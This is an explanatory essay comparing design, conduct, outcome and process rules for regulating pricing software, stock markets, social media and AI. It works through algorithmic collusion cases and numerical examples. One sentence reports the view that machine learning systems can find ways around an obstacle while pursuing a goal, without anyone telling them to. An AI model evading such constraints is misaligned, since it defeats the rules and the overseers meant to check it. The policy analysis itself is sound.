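# Regulating the Design of Systems Instead of the Conduct of People: Pricing Software, Stock Markets, Social Media and AI

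## What design rules, conduct rules, outcome rules and process duties are

Regulation by design means setting legal requirements for how a product or system works, so that the product or system itself limits the harm it can do. In the United States, for example, hundreds of federal standards require automakers to build cars with particular capabilities in lighting, stability, braking and occupant protection. State laws regulate people's conduct by deciding who may drive and requiring people to wear seat belts. Lawmakers face a similar choice over software that sets rents, trades shares, ranks posts or acts on a user's behalf. That choice is harder because many systems reacting to one another may cause harm even when everyone involved obeys the law.

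Regulators can use four kinds of rule, which differ in what an inspector or court has to establish. A *design rule* applies to a property of the system, such as the data it takes in, its features, its speed or its default settings, regardless of anyone's intent. A *conduct rule* applies to an act by a person or firm, often together with a state of mind, such as rivals agreeing on a price or a seller deceiving a buyer. An *outcome rule* limits the harm itself or attaches a payment to it, and lets the firm decide how to reduce it. A *process duty* requires a firm to assess its risks, plan, keep records and submit to audits, but lets it choose its own safety measures.

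Suppose a private company owns the roads on a housing estate, and cars keep hitting pedestrians there. The town could set a speed limit, which is a conduct rule. To enforce it, a police officer needs to know only how fast a car was going, though many other conduct offences require bad intention. The town could instead require the company to build a speed hump of a certain height every 80 metres, which is a design rule. An inspector can check compliance with a tape measure, and the reason a hump is missing doesn't matter. The humps slow drivers who have never heard of the rule, but they also slow ambulances.

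The town could instead charge the company $50,000 for every accident that injures someone. The company might build speed humps, narrow the road, hire wardens or just pay the charge. The town has to count accidents and decide which ones the road caused, and the charge has little effect if the company has no money. Finally, the town could order the company to write a road safety plan, which requires it to survey the estate, list the dangers, choose remedies, check that they work, and show its records to an auditor. A careful company will find dangers that no town official had thought of, but a careless one may produce excellent records without making the road safer.

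Process duties are common in industry. Coglianese and Lazer (2003) called them "management-based regulation" in their paper of that name, which sorts rules by whether they apply to a firm's planning, actions or output. One of their cases is the American rule of 1996 for meat and poultry plants. Inspectors had relied on looking at and smelling carcasses, which rarely reveals microbes. The new rule made each plant chart its production, find the points at which it could control contamination, set its own limit for each, monitor those points and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that this approach suits industries whose firms differ widely and whose harmful outputs are hard to measure.

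*Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* (2018), a chapter by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, sets out a related scheme. It separates rules that require a means from rules that require an end, and rules aimed at one cause of a problem from rules aimed at the whole problem. Emissions taxes and liability for oil spills count as ends in this scheme, and both are outcome rules in the sense used above. Neither scheme, however, separates design from conduct. Installing a particular valve and inspecting it at set intervals both count as means. That is reasonable for a chemical plant but less so for automated systems, because software can raise a price on a day when nobody at the firm does anything.

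Some rules are hard to classify. A requirement that an electrical component pass a shock test is a design rule, because the inspector tests the component itself, before anyone is hurt. But like an outcome rule, it lets the firm decide how to meet it, and the National Academies classify it as a rule about ends.

### Lessig's four forces and regulation by design

The idea that a built environment can regulate people as law does became prominent in the 1990s through arguments about the internet. Judge Frank Easterbrook had told a conference that there was no more a "law of cyberspace" than a "law of the horse", meaning that general legal principles were enough. Lessig (1999), in *The Law of the Horse*, replied that studying the internet could reveal something general about how behaviour is regulated. He identified four forces that regulate it. Law threatens punishment, social norms work through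 a community's disapproval, and markets work through price. The fourth is architecture, the physical world as people find it or have made it. A wall blocks a snoop's view, and a highway between two neighbourhoods keeps their residents apart. Online, the architecture is code. A site that demands a password keeps out anyone without one, whatever the law says about trespass.

Law can also act through the other three forces. Lessig's example is a government that wants people to smoke less. It can act directly by banning smoking. It can use the market by taxing cigarettes, use norms by paying for advertisements, or change the architecture of cigarettes by making manufacturers cut the nicotine. A design rule is the last of these, a law that works through how a thing is built. Lessig also sketched a design rule for the web. Browser makers would have to offer a "kids mode" that signaled to websites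 that the user was a minor and withheld identifying data, and websites would have to block adult material when they received the signal. He thought the rule would be easy to enforce because two companies then made about 90% of browsers.

Reidenberg (1998) made the connection before Lessig, arguing in *Lex Informatica* that technical capabilities and system design choices impose rules on the people who use a network, and that policymakers should recognise and encourage such rules. Grimmelmann (2005), in *Regulation by Software*, criticises the comparison with walls and highways. He argues that software is neither law nor architecture, because it applies rules mechanically, its workings may be hidden, users cannot ignore it, and it can fail suddenly. Hidden workings matter a good deal for design rules. A driver can see a speed hump, but a tenant cannot see whose data the software used to calculate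 the rent, so someone else has to check.

Legislators have since taken up the idea as "regulation by design", a label that covers rules of quite different strength. *Regulating Machine Learning by Design* (Almada, 2023) defines it as law that specifies requirements for a computer system and leaves designers to choose the technical means. Article 25 of the EU's data protection regulation tells firms to build in the principles of data protection but prescribes no particular measure. The firm must weigh the risks, the state of the art and the cost, so the article works much like a process duty. The EU's AI Act, still a proposal when Almada wrote, required high-risk systems to be capable of logging events automatically. This is a design rule in the full sense, because an inspector can check for that capability and a system without it does not comply.

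Almada thinks the technique is powerful but narrow. It works best where people accept the requirement as legitimate, where a programmer can express it as an if–then statement, and where the system can change when the law does. Machine learning systems seldom meet all these conditions, because they produce statistical outputs and many firms rent models they cannot alter from a large provider. Another danger is that designers will pursue the law's goal only as far as a technical requirement can express it. Almada reasons from the text of EU provisions and does not measure their effects, but the conditions are a useful first check on any proposed design rule.

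### Before the harm and after it

A regulator can apply any of the four kinds of rule before or after the harm. Lawyers use *ex ante* for rules that apply before the harm, such as standards, approvals and bans, and *ex post* for those that apply after it, such as lawsuits and fines. Lessig noted that law punishes people after they act, whereas architecture, such as a brick wall, stops them immediately. But a law that requires a wall is separate from the wall itself, and a regulator can apply that law at either time. Here are the possibilities for the housing estate.

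| Kind of rule | Ex ante | Ex post |
|---|---|---|
| Design rule | The town opens the road only after an inspector has measured the humps | A court asks whether a road without humps was defective |
| Conduct rule | Police stop a speeding driver before he hits anyone | A court asks whether the driver who hit a child was speeding |
| Outcome rule | The company must buy insurance against accidents before it opens the road | The town bills the company for each accident |
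| Process duty | The town must approve the safety plan first | After an accident, an auditor asks whether the company followed its plan |

The food rule shows that timing is a separate decision. American meat plants need no prior approval for their safety plans, though an inspector can later find a plan inadequate. Other process duties require firms to submit their plans first. A rule that applies after a harm can also help prevent it. In the National Academies' example, cleaners put out wet-floor signs without an inspector demanding them, because the prospect of a lawsuit is enough. The central question in the economics of liability is how far that prospect can replace regulation. Some scholars of technology law doubt that it goes far enough. *Lex Reformatica* (Katyal 2022) includes a preference for remedies that apply before harm occurs among its five principles for reform, after what the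 essay describes as decades of muted or absent regulation of the internet.

One objection to this distinction is that a rule requiring a safety guard on a machine is also a conduct rule, because selling the machine without a guard is something a firm does and somebody at the firm decides on.

Choosing a design is conduct, and a court can treat it as such, but a design rule differs from a conduct rule in what the injured person must prove. In the product liability case *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man was seriously injured while operating a high-lift loader on a construction site. The California Supreme Court held that the jury must look at the product and not at the manufacturer's conduct, and that the plaintiff need not prove negligence. The evidence concerns how the loader behaves, what its users expect of it, and what a safer version would have cost or made worse. Under this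 design test, a manufacturer can take every care and still lose. The court applied the test years after the manufacturer had built the loader, and only because someone had been hurt.

Judging a design can be close to judging conduct. American courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a product must be as safe as ordinary consumers expect. Under the risk-utility test, courts weigh the dangers of the design against its benefits. According to *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024), about half the states have dropped or restricted the first test in favour of the second. A jury that asks whether a reasonable alternative was available comes close to asking whether the manufacturer was unreasonable to reject it. But the jury can answer without finding out what anyone at the firm knew or intended, which is often the hardest thing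 to prove about an automated system.

A new EU directive extends the product test to software by including it in the definition of "product", according to the European Parliament's summary. The law firm Covington (2025) explains that the directive makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault. It covers products that firms place on the market after 9 December 2026. In the United States, plaintiffs have brought defective design claims against social media platforms.

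### Emergent harm

Conduct rules have the most trouble with *emergent harm*, which arises when many parts or actors interact, though none of them causes or intends it alone. Braess's paradox, a puzzle about traffic, is an example with exact numbers.

Every morning 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to a city by one of two routes. Each route has a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes, and a narrow road, which takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. The narrow road comes first on the northern route and last on the southern route. The drivers split evenly, so each narrow road carries 2,000 cars and takes 20 minutes, and everyone arrives after 65 minutes.

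Now the town opens a short link between the two midpoints that takes almost no time to drive. A driver can take the northern narrow road, cross over and finish on the southern narrow road. The first driver to do this needs only 40 minutes. Others follow, until all 4,000 cars are using both narrow roads, each of which now takes 40 minutes. The journey has risen to 80 minutes, but nobody gains by going back, because any route with a wide road in it would take 85. Together the drivers lose 1,000 hours every morning. No driver has broken the speed limit or made any agreement with the others, and if one driver stayed at home, each of the others would save 1.2 seconds.

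A conduct rule about driving would not help here, because no driver is doing anything wrong. A design rule that closes the link restores the 65-minute journey. An outcome rule can do slightly better in theory. If each driver paid for the delay he added to everyone else's journey, about 500 would still use the link and the average journey would fall to 64.7 minutes. But to set that charge, the town would have to know how traffic affects travel time on each road. A process duty might lead the town to model the traffic before it opened the link, if its engineers thought to ask whether the link could make journeys longer.

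Emergent harm differs from an accident. If a tyre bursts and a van hits a wall, nobody meant it to happen, but one chain of events leads from the tyre to the wall, and courts can trace it under ordinary liability law. Emergent harm also differs from harm that one firm foresaw. If the town's engineers had predicted the 80 minutes and the town had opened the link anyway for the toll revenue, we could condemn that decision and hold the town responsible. This boundary moves over time, because once somebody has measured the delay and told the town, leaving the link open begins to look like conduct.

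In writing about AI, the word "emergent" often has another meaning. Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, applies it to capabilities that appear unexpectedly as developers build larger models. Kolt also argues that developers have little reason to prevent damage that spreads thinly across society, because they do not bear its cost. Such harm may come from a single source, whereas in the traffic example the people who cause the harm are also its victims.

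Most of the evidence on how the kinds of rule compare comes from four fields. In antitrust, competing landlords and sellers get prices from software, and the question is whether a law built around agreements can cover price rises that no one agreed on, or whether regulators have to write rules for the software. Stock exchanges automatically pause trading when prices move too far, and some have deliberately slowed trading, so their experience can show whether a design rule removes a harm or only shifts it. The dispute over social media is about proof, because a regulator who wants to change a recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees, must first know which features cause the harm. The change must then also comply with free speech law. In AI, where the technology changes every few months, the question is whether design rules should apply to the model or to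 the environment in which AI agents, systems that take actions on a user's behalf over many steps, interact with one another.

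## The case for regulating design

Sometimes a regulator can measure a harm but find nobody who broke a law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, applies only when firms agree with one another. Rivals can legally keep prices high just by watching one another, a practice economists call tacit collusion. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, cites a federal appeals court that said tacit collusion was not a violation "and probably shouldn't be". Courts worry that a ban would punish firms for ordinary competitive decisions.

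Some lawyers fit software into this law by treating it as a person. In 2017 Maureen Ohlhausen, then acting chair of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested replacing the word "algorithm" with "a guy named Bob". If Bob may not collect rivals' secret prices and then tell each of them what to charge, software may not do it either. This approach works well when software does what a human go-between would do. But Chen objects that software can also raise prices in ways that no human go-between could, because algorithms "are not humans or rational agents and do not behave as such".

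Supporters of design rules also point to practical advantages. A single vendor's software can set prices for thousands of shops. One study that Chen cites found that one company had more than 55,000 Amazon merchants as customers for its repricing software. Changing the software corrects all the shops that use it, without a separate case against each merchant. An inspector can also see how often a price changes without searching emails for a motive. Lawsuits are slow. The Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, in August 2024 and announced a settlement in November 2025. A program that changes a price once a day would have changed it about 450 times in that period.

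### Three features of pricing software

Chen wants regulators to judge pricing software by how it is built, and she picks out three features. One is commitment to a fixed strategy. A cartel of human managers lasts only as long as each one keeps choosing to obey it. Software follows the same instructions until somebody rewrites them, which firms seldom do because it takes time and money. Sellers can therefore lock into a pricing pattern without communicating. In one case, two Amazon booksellers' simple pricing programs reacted to each other until the price of a textbook passed $23 million.

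Prices can rise whether sellers use similar or different programs. In simulations, identical learning programs have kept prices near the monopoly level by punishing price cuts, though in at least one experiment this effect mostly disappeared when researchers mixed different programs. A sophisticated program may also stop cutting prices when it faces a crude one that always undercuts its rivals, because a price cut would win no customers.

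Chen therefore proposes limiting particular technical settings whose effects outsiders can observe, such as how often a seller may change a price. She rejects a general duty to build software that cannot collude, which Margrethe Vestager, then the European competition commissioner, had called for. It is unclear how an engineer would turn that duty into a specification. The cost of complying might also drive out all but a few large vendors, leaving the market for pricing software with a competition problem of its own.

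Another feature is the data the software uses, which determines what it can react to. A program might use only its owner's sales records, or also the prices that rivals post publicly, or even rivals' private costs and plans. Chen would restrict the private data by regulating the companies that pool it, because a regulator can watch a few data brokers more easily than every seller in a market. Connecticut has passed a law of this kind for rental software.

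She is less sure about public prices. When German petrol stations adopted pricing software, their margins rose by about 15% on average, and researchers found no sign that they had exchanged private data. Part of the rise came from better tracking of demand and part from collusive pricing. A ban on using rivals' posted prices might prevent the collusive part, but an inspector would have to prove that a program had used a price that anyone could see. Newer theory supports the focus on data but doesn't settle which data regulators should restrict. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) reports that when sellers update at different times, collusive results depend strongly on which data the programs use to set prices.

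The last feature is that a third party supplies the software. On one theory, the vendor's own interests protect shoppers. If its software pushed prices too high at the shops using it, a shop without the software could undercut them, and the software would lose its appeal. But small choices by a vendor can also raise prices. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had participants build pricing programs on a dashboard and compete with one another. The researchers added common features of commercial tools, including warnings about price wars, ready-made strategies and advice from a language model. Most of these additions raised prices, because participants started at higher prices and built more cooperative programs.

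Chen therefore argues for rules for the vendor or marketplace instead of the individual seller. She cites a simulation in which a marketplace lowered prices by steering buyers towards sellers with a record of competitive pricing. She also cites the RealPage settlement, which limits the data the software can use and gives landlords more control over its settings.

Chen leaves much to antitrust. Section 1 still suits cases where rivals adopt the same strategy from one provider and feed it private data, and a settlement in such a case can impose design changes. Monopoly law and merger review can keep the software market from shrinking to a few vendors. RealPage's product, for example, grew out of the purchase of three competitors.

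### How one faster seller can raise everyone's prices

The idea of limiting how often prices change comes from the economist Alexander MacKay and the legal scholar Samuel Weinstein, who argued in 2022 that one seller with faster software can raise prices across a market without collusion. Their argument is based on a model in Brown and MacKay (2023), *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*.

Two online pharmacies sell the same allergy tablets, which cost them $5 a pack. Each pharmacy sells 112 packs a day, minus 10 for every dollar of its own price, plus 8 for every dollar of its rival's. If both set their prices at the same time once a week, each charges $13.50 and earns $722.50 a day. If only one raised its price to $14.50, it would sell ten fewer packs a day and earn $712.50, so neither raises its price.

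Now one pharmacy buys software that resets its price every hour, and the other knows it. If the slow pharmacy raises its price to $14.50, the fast one raises its own from $13.50 to $13.90, which is now its most profitable price. That sends about three sales back to the slow pharmacy, which now earns about $743 a day, enough to make its increase worthwhile. The slow pharmacy does best by charging $15.50, which earns it about $750 a day. The fast one then charges $14.30 and earns about $865, and customers pay more at both. The slow pharmacy no longer has much reason to cut its price, because the fast one would follow within the hour. It doesn't want to buy the faster software either, because if both were fast, the price would fall back to $13.50.

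Even a law against tacit collusion would miss this, because each pharmacy is making as much money as it can given what the other will do. Colluding firms give up sales now to avoid a price war later, and they usually charge similar prices, while the two pharmacies charge different ones.

Brown and MacKay studied hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drug at five online retailers in 2018 and 2019. The retailer with the fastest software had the lowest prices. Two retailers that changed prices only on Sundays charged over 25% more than it did for the same products. Customer loyalty or other factors could also cause such gaps, so Brown and MacKay estimated demand from the data and simulated the same market with equally fast sellers. Actual prices were about 5% higher than the simulated ones. That difference matters to shoppers, but the estimate depends on the model and covers only one kind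 of product.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), a later theoretical paper, models a fast seller that also commits to its pricing rule for many periods. The seller can then force prices up even against a rival that cares only about today's profit and so cannot collude. Shoppers can end up worse off than under full collusion.

MacKay and Weinstein prefer a rule that would make every seller in a market set its prices at the same time, say at 6 a.m., and keep them until the next day. Both pharmacies would return to $13.50, and an inspector would need only the prices and the times they were set. MacKay and Weinstein concede that the rule would slow sellers' response to sudden changes in demand, and that setting prices at the same time might make collusion easier. They also considered banning software from using rivals' prices. Sellers could then still change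 prices at any hour, but an inspector would have to examine every program. For stock markets, some economists have proposed a change similar to the timing rule, which would slow trading by replacing continuous trading with frequent auctions.

Rules on petrol prices are the nearest real test. Since 2011, Austria has let petrol stations raise prices only at noon, though they may cut them at any time. Western Australia makes stations report the next day's price by 2 p.m. and keep it for 24 hours from 6 a.m., which is much closer to what MacKay and Weinstein propose. A study of both places found that prices fell in Austria but did not change significantly in Western Australia. However, Western Australia meant its rule to help drivers compare prices, and its stations may not have differed in how quickly they changed prices, which the theory requires.

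Germany introduced a noon rule in April 2026. The government's first evaluation, which the trade magazine Autohaus reported in *12-Uhr-Regel*, found that fuel had probably not become cheaper, though prices were steadier over the day. The motorists' club ADAC says the rule has instead widened price swings during the day and wants the government to abolish it, according to Rundschau Online's *ADAC fordert Abschaffung der 12-Uhr-Regel an Tankstellen* (2026). The German rule restricts only increases, so a station with faster software can still undercut a slower one all afternoon. Its disappointing result is therefore weak evidence about how a rule that fixes all prices for a day would work.

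### Design powers for digital regulators

*Designing Policymaking Mechanisms for Regulatory Dynamism* (Cohen, Edwards and colleagues, 2025), a concept paper from Georgetown University, makes a parallel case for websites, apps and other digital services. Regulators tend to give firms broad orders, such as not to deceive consumers, and act when a firm disobeys. But a firm can change its website in real time, while an American agency takes about four years on average to write a rule. The Federal Trade Commission has repeatedly challenged companies over "dark patterns", screens that manipulate users, for example by making a subscription hard to cancel, but designers can produce new versions faster than the agency can bring cases.

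Cohen and colleagues want Congress to let agencies write design specifications. For interfaces, an agency could set the number of clicks a task may take, or how a site must display its prices. For data, it could require a phone to keep location records on the device, or limit how many times a user can forward a message. An advantage of numerical limits is that the agency can start with a guess, watch what happens and adjust the number. Firms would also have to notify regulators before they launched or significantly changed some systems, so that government experts and approved outside researchers could try to make them fail. Testing would continue after launch, because some harms appear only when a system interacts with others. The riskiest systems might need a licence, as new drugs and aircraft designs do.

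Supporters of the proposal also doubt the alternatives. Cohen and colleagues say outcome rules can work very well when the firms and products are well defined and the target is easy to measure, but digital services often meet neither condition. Leaving the details to firms and their auditors can turn compliance into box-ticking. However, Cohen and colleagues do not test any of their own tools, and most would need new legislation. Courts could also strike down such rules, as a federal appeals court did in 2020 with a Securities and Exchange Commission rule that set up an experiment with trading fees.

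### What supporters have to show

A design rule is worth having only if the regulator can identify the feature that causes the harm, which is hard even with full access to the software. In a submission to the UK competition authority, MacKay and Brown discussed programs that set a price as a simple function of a rival's price, for example by cutting it 50 cents for every dollar the rival cuts. Depending on the numbers in the formula, such programs can produce either competitive prices or cartel prices, so an inspector could read all the code and still not know which to expect. Banning all such programs would also ban the harmless ones.

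The feature may also turn out to be a person's choice. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) examines programs that learn prices by trial and error. Prices rise well above the competitive level when designers coordinate their settings, but only slightly above it when each designer chooses independently. If that holds in real markets, the main problem is coordination between designers, and a rule on conduct fits that better than a rule on design.

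The rule must also be hard for firms to evade. Software barred from using a rival's private data might get much the same result from public data, because the two are often related. Cohen and colleagues add that machine learning systems can find ways around an obstacle while pursuing a goal, without anyone telling them to. A timing rule is harder to break undetected. Germany's cartel office has recorded many apparent breaches of the noon rule by stations, and state authorities are now examining the data, according to Radio Hamburg's *Hamburger Kartellbehörde prüft Verstöße gegen 12-Uhr-Regel*.

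Finally, the rule has to do less harm than it prevents. Chen criticises a New York law that bans rent recommendation software even when it uses only public information, because the law could cover ordinary market analysis. She also warns that a bill in Congress against pricing software that uses competitors' private data could threaten Uber, since its drivers are arguably independent competitors who share data with it. Under a daily price freeze, a grocer could not mark down ripe fruit in the afternoon, and a shop that ran short of heaters in a cold spell could not raise the price until morning. MacKay and Weinstein conjecture that such losses would be small for many consumer goods.

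## The case for regulating conduct

Supporters of conduct rules object that a design rule applies to everyone who uses the banned feature, including people who use it harmlessly. A daily price freeze, for example, stops a grocer who has done nothing wrong from marking down his ripe fruit. A design rule also writes into law whichever technical solution looked best at the time, and firms will lobby over its wording because a small change can hurt a rival. A conduct rule, such as the ban on price fixing, describes a wrong in general terms, and a court then decides from the evidence whether a particular firm has committed it.

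### Wrongly condemning and wrongly clearing

Courts and regulators can condemn a harmless practice or clear a harmful one. Antitrust lawyers call the resulting losses *error costs*. They compare legal rules by adding both kinds of loss to the cost of enforcement.

Suppose 1,000 shops use pricing software. In 100 of them, it keeps prices artificially high, which costs each shop's customers $1 million a year. In the other 900, it cuts waste and saves each shop's customers $200,000 a year. If the government does nothing, customers lose $100 million a year. If it bans the software, they avoid that loss but give up $180 million a year in savings.

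Suppose courts examine the programs one by one, at a cost of $30 million a year. They catch 60 of the 100 harmful programs and wrongly condemn 45 of the 900 harmless ones. The 40 programs they miss cost customers $40 million, and the 45 mistaken bans cost $9 million. The total is $79 million, which is less than the cost of either a ban or doing nothing.

A ban would cost less than case-by-case enforcement if harmful programs were more common. If 400 of the programs were harmful and the courts were just as accurate, enforcement would cost $196 million and a ban $120 million. A narrower design rule could also cost less than enforcement in the original example. If 80 of the harmful programs and 90 of the harmless ones shared some feature, banning that feature would cost $38 million plus the cost of inspections. The case for conduct rules therefore depends on how common the harm is and whether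 a regulator can find such a feature in advance.

### Lambert's comparison of remedies

The law professor Thomas Lambert doubts that regulators can do this for large digital platforms. His *Addressing Big Tech's Market Power* (2022) compares antitrust law with rules that prescribe behaviour in advance and with continuous supervision by an expert agency. He calls the rules set in advance "ex ante conduct rules", but most of his examples are design rules in the sense used here, because compliance depends on a property of the platform, such as whether users can delete an app that came with the phone.

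Each remedy has a drawback. Antitrust is slow and hard to predict. An agency that supervises the same few companies for years may come to serve their interests. To write a good prescriptive rule in advance, a regulator must know which future actions the rule would prevent, what customers would have gained from them and how much harm the rule would avoid, and nobody has all that information.

One bill in Congress sought to encourage other sellers to invest by stopping Amazon from selling its own products on its site. But Amazon's own-brand batteries give shoppers a cheap alternative to Energizer and Duracell, and there is little left to invent in ordinary batteries. Other proposals would stop a platform from ranking its own products above more deserving ones from rivals, so the regulator would need a formula for what is deserving. Counting clicks would not be enough, because people tend to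 click on whatever appears at the top.

A third proposal would let users delete pre-installed apps. Google gives phone makers its Android operating system free and earns money when people use its search engine and browser. Lambert expects that Google would charge for Android or invest less in it if users could remove both. Apple, which pays for its operating system by selling phones, would have less to lose. The proposal could favour Apple's way of financing software over Google's.

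Lobbying is another worry. Lambert notes that the EU's Digital Markets Act, then a proposal, would cover Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple but not Spotify, Europe's largest technology platform. Spotify had complained to the European Commission about Apple's app store.

Lambert concludes that antitrust's drawbacks are the least serious. A court can be fairly quick. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued Apple in August 2020 and had a ruling 13 months later, though both sides appealed. Later cases should also be easier, because firms can read the earlier rulings. But his examples are predictions based on companies' incentives, and he did not measure the effects of such rules. He also concedes in a footnote that courts face the same lack of knowledge when they order a firm to behave in a particular way, and that companies can use lawsuits, as well as lobbying, to weaken rivals.

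### Rules and standards

Lambert's comparison depends partly on an older distinction between rules and standards. A speed limit is a rule, because drivers know what it requires before they set off. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, because a court decides after an accident what care the driver should have taken. Both regulate conduct, but design law also uses rules and standards. A requirement for a speed hump every 80 metres is a rule, while the California court that judged the high-lift loader applied a standard.

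*Rules versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares the costs of the two kinds of law. Rules usually cost more to create, because lawmakers must work out in advance what the law requires. Standards cost more to use, because people who want to obey the law and judges who apply it must work this out each time. The choice therefore depends on how often the same situation comes up.

Say a rule costs $2 million to write and a standard costs $200,000. Each time a situation arises, it costs $1,000 to apply the rule, or $10,000 in lawyers and experts to apply the standard. The totals are equal at 200 situations, and beyond that the rule is cheaper. But if there are 300 situations of ten kinds, and each kind needs its own rule, the rules would cost $20.3 million and the standard only $3.2 million.

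On this test, a limit on how often a price may change is best written as a rule, because sellers change prices millions of times in much the same way. A standard works better for an unusual contract between two rivals. Collusion by software falls somewhere in between, because programs differ but thousands of sellers may use the same one.

Kaplow (2012) points out in *General Characteristics of Rules* that how detailed a law is and when lawmakers supply the detail are separate questions. A ban that catches harmless uses may simply be too crude. A price freeze, for example, could exempt fresh food. But somebody has to write and police each exemption, and other industries will ask for their own.

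### Updating conduct law for software

Conduct law can also go out of date, because judges rely on presumptions about how people gather information, send signals and cope with uncertainty. For example, raising a price alone is risky for a seller, because rivals may not follow. The Federal Trade Commission alleges that Amazon used software to predict which rivals would follow an increase, and made more than $1 billion in extra profit. Gal and Padilla (2024), in *A General Framework for Analyzing the Effects of Algorithms on Optimal Competition*, argue that presumptions designed for people often make courts more likely to clear harmful software and, less often, more likely to condemn harmless software.

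Gal and Padilla sort the effects on competition law into six groups: rules that need no change, rules that stay the same but matter more, rules that should become stricter, rules that should become laxer, cases where courts need different evidence, and cases where the law needs a new prohibition. Judges could make several of these changes by altering what each side has to prove, without writing a list of permitted software features.

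The economist Meher Sethi proposes a larger change in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026), which argues that tacit collusion by software already counts as an unlawful agreement under the Sherman Act. American courts have not gone that far, and in 2025 a federal appeals court found only lawful parallel conduct among competing hotels that licensed the same pricing software.

In Sethi's account, courts tolerate tacit collusion between people because it is difficult to prove and to remedy. If two petrol stations raise their prices on the same morning, they may be following each other, or their fuel may have become more expensive, and a judge cannot know what the owners were thinking. Even if the judge knew they were following each other, no order would be sensible. Making the stations hide their prices from each other would also hide them from drivers, and judges are poorly placed to set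 the price of petrol.

Sethi thinks software removes both problems. Experts can read or test a program, and a court can ban one program while leaving the firm free to use another and to display its prices. The evidence needed and the terms of the court's order would depend on the kind of software.

| Software | Evidence of collusion | Court order |
|---|---|---|
| A program that follows fixed instructions | An expert finds code that ties the seller's price to a rival's | Switch off or delete the program |
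| A program that learns prices by trial and error | An expert runs a copy in a simulation, makes a rival cut its price, and sees whether the program punishes the cut | Keep rivals' past prices out of its memory, or train it with a penalty for collusive strategies |
| One vendor's program used by competing firms | The users' average price rises as more rivals adopt the program, after allowing for costs and other influences | End the vendor's contracts with those firms |

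The firm could still defend itself by showing that its software had benefits. The other side would then have to show that a different program could provide the same benefits without the coordination. One study that Sethi cites fits the vendor test. In German markets with only two nearby petrol stations, pricing software did not affect margins when one station adopted it, but margins rose by 29% when both did.

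Sethi also argues against design rules on data. Without pooling rivals' private data, a vendor can recommend a small price increase to all its clients at once, look at each client's own sales, and repeat until profits stop rising. A ban on sharing private data would not prevent this, but it would stop vendors from using shared data to help clients compete. Sethi would judge the vendor by whether its software's objective is to maximise the clients' combined profit.

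### A design order reached through a conduct rule

Every order in the table changes which software a firm may use or how that software works. Sethi therefore uses a conduct rule to reach a design order, so courts would be regulating design one case at a time. Much of the evidence is also about design.

Such a court order still differs from a general design rule, because the court hears evidence about the actual program, the firm can explain why it uses the program, and the order binds only the parties to the case. Tenants and shoppers can also sue without waiting for an agency, and private plaintiffs brought most of the early American cases about pricing software. But a judge who decides what a program may remember is doing an engineer's job, and faces the lack of knowledge that Lambert conceded in his footnote.

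The test for fixed instructions is also too broad. Sethi calls simple price-matching programs unambiguous examples of collusion, but MacKay and Brown pointed out that such programs can also produce competitive prices. Sethi himself says that watching rivals' prices in order to respond aggressively "is the essence of competition".

In the example of the two online pharmacies, the test and the order could both fail. An expert would flag the fast pharmacy's software because it ties the pharmacy's price to the slow one's, although the software is only choosing the most profitable price. If a court then removed past prices from the software's memory, little would change, because the software can keep both prices above $13.50 using only the slow pharmacy's current price.

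### Responsibility without intent, and in time

Supporters of conduct rules must show that the law can hold someone responsible for harm that nobody intended. Sethi argues that antitrust law already does this. Rivals may openly intend to follow each other's prices without breaking the law, and an agreement can be illegal even if the parties' motives are good. Intent matters mainly as evidence of likely effects. Firms are also responsible for what their employees do, which is why they train and monitor them. If firms were equally responsible for their software, they would have a reason to test it before using it.

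That reasoning is strongest when one firm's program causes the harm by itself. Responsibility is harder to assign when the harm emerges from several programs interacting. Whether a learning program keeps prices high can depend on which programs it competes with, so a firm could test its program against several likely rivals, find no problem, and then face one it had not tried. Holding both firms liable would encourage more testing, but it could also punish a firm that had taken every reasonable precaution. If courts excused careful firms, customers would bear the harm.

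Supporters also have to show that conduct law can work before harm becomes irreversible. The prospect of damages can deter a firm from causing harm, and a judge can sometimes order it to stop while a case continues. But someone first has to notice the harm and gather evidence. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that pricing software cost American renters $3.8 billion in 2023, according to Sethi. At that rate, renters would have lost nearly $5 billion in the 15 months between the Justice Department's lawsuit against RealPage and the settlement. Damages could repay some of that money, but a tenant who had to move out would not get their home back. A court could not act in time to stop a stock market crash that is over in minutes, and the threat of a lawsuit would have little effect on traders who did not foresee the crash.

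## The case for leaving the design to the firm

A design rule depends on what a regulator knows about a system, and a conduct rule on what a court can find out, but the firm that built the system usually knows more than either. Two approaches therefore let the firm choose its own safeguards. Supporters of liability would make the firm pay for the harm its system does, which gives it a reason to use what it knows. Supporters of process duties would require it to look for dangers, plan against them and keep records for an inspector.

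### Shavell's conditions for relying on liability

Courts can hold a firm liable for harm in two ways. Under strict liability, which is an outcome rule, the firm pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if the harm resulted from its failure to take reasonable care. Negligence is a conduct rule, but the firm still decides how to be careful.

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four conditions for choosing between liability and safety regulation. Liability works better when firms know more than the government about a risk and how to reduce it. It works worse when a firm could not pay for all the harm it might do, or when victims may not sue because each has lost too little, the harm took years to appear, or nobody can tell which firm caused it. The fourth condition, administrative cost, tends to favour liability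 because courts have nothing to do until someone is hurt. Shavell concluded that existing law broadly fits these conditions, since governments mostly leave everyday accidents to liability but directly regulate serious hazards to health or the environment.

Suppose a company stores dangerous chemicals beside a town, and each year there is a 5% chance of a leak that would do $100 million of damage. A better alarm costs $2 million a year and cuts the chance to 2%. Average damage falls from $5 million a year to $2 million, so the alarm is worth buying because it prevents $3 million of harm a year. If the company has to pay for the damage from every leak, it will buy the alarm to save that $3 million, even if the regulator knows none of these figures.

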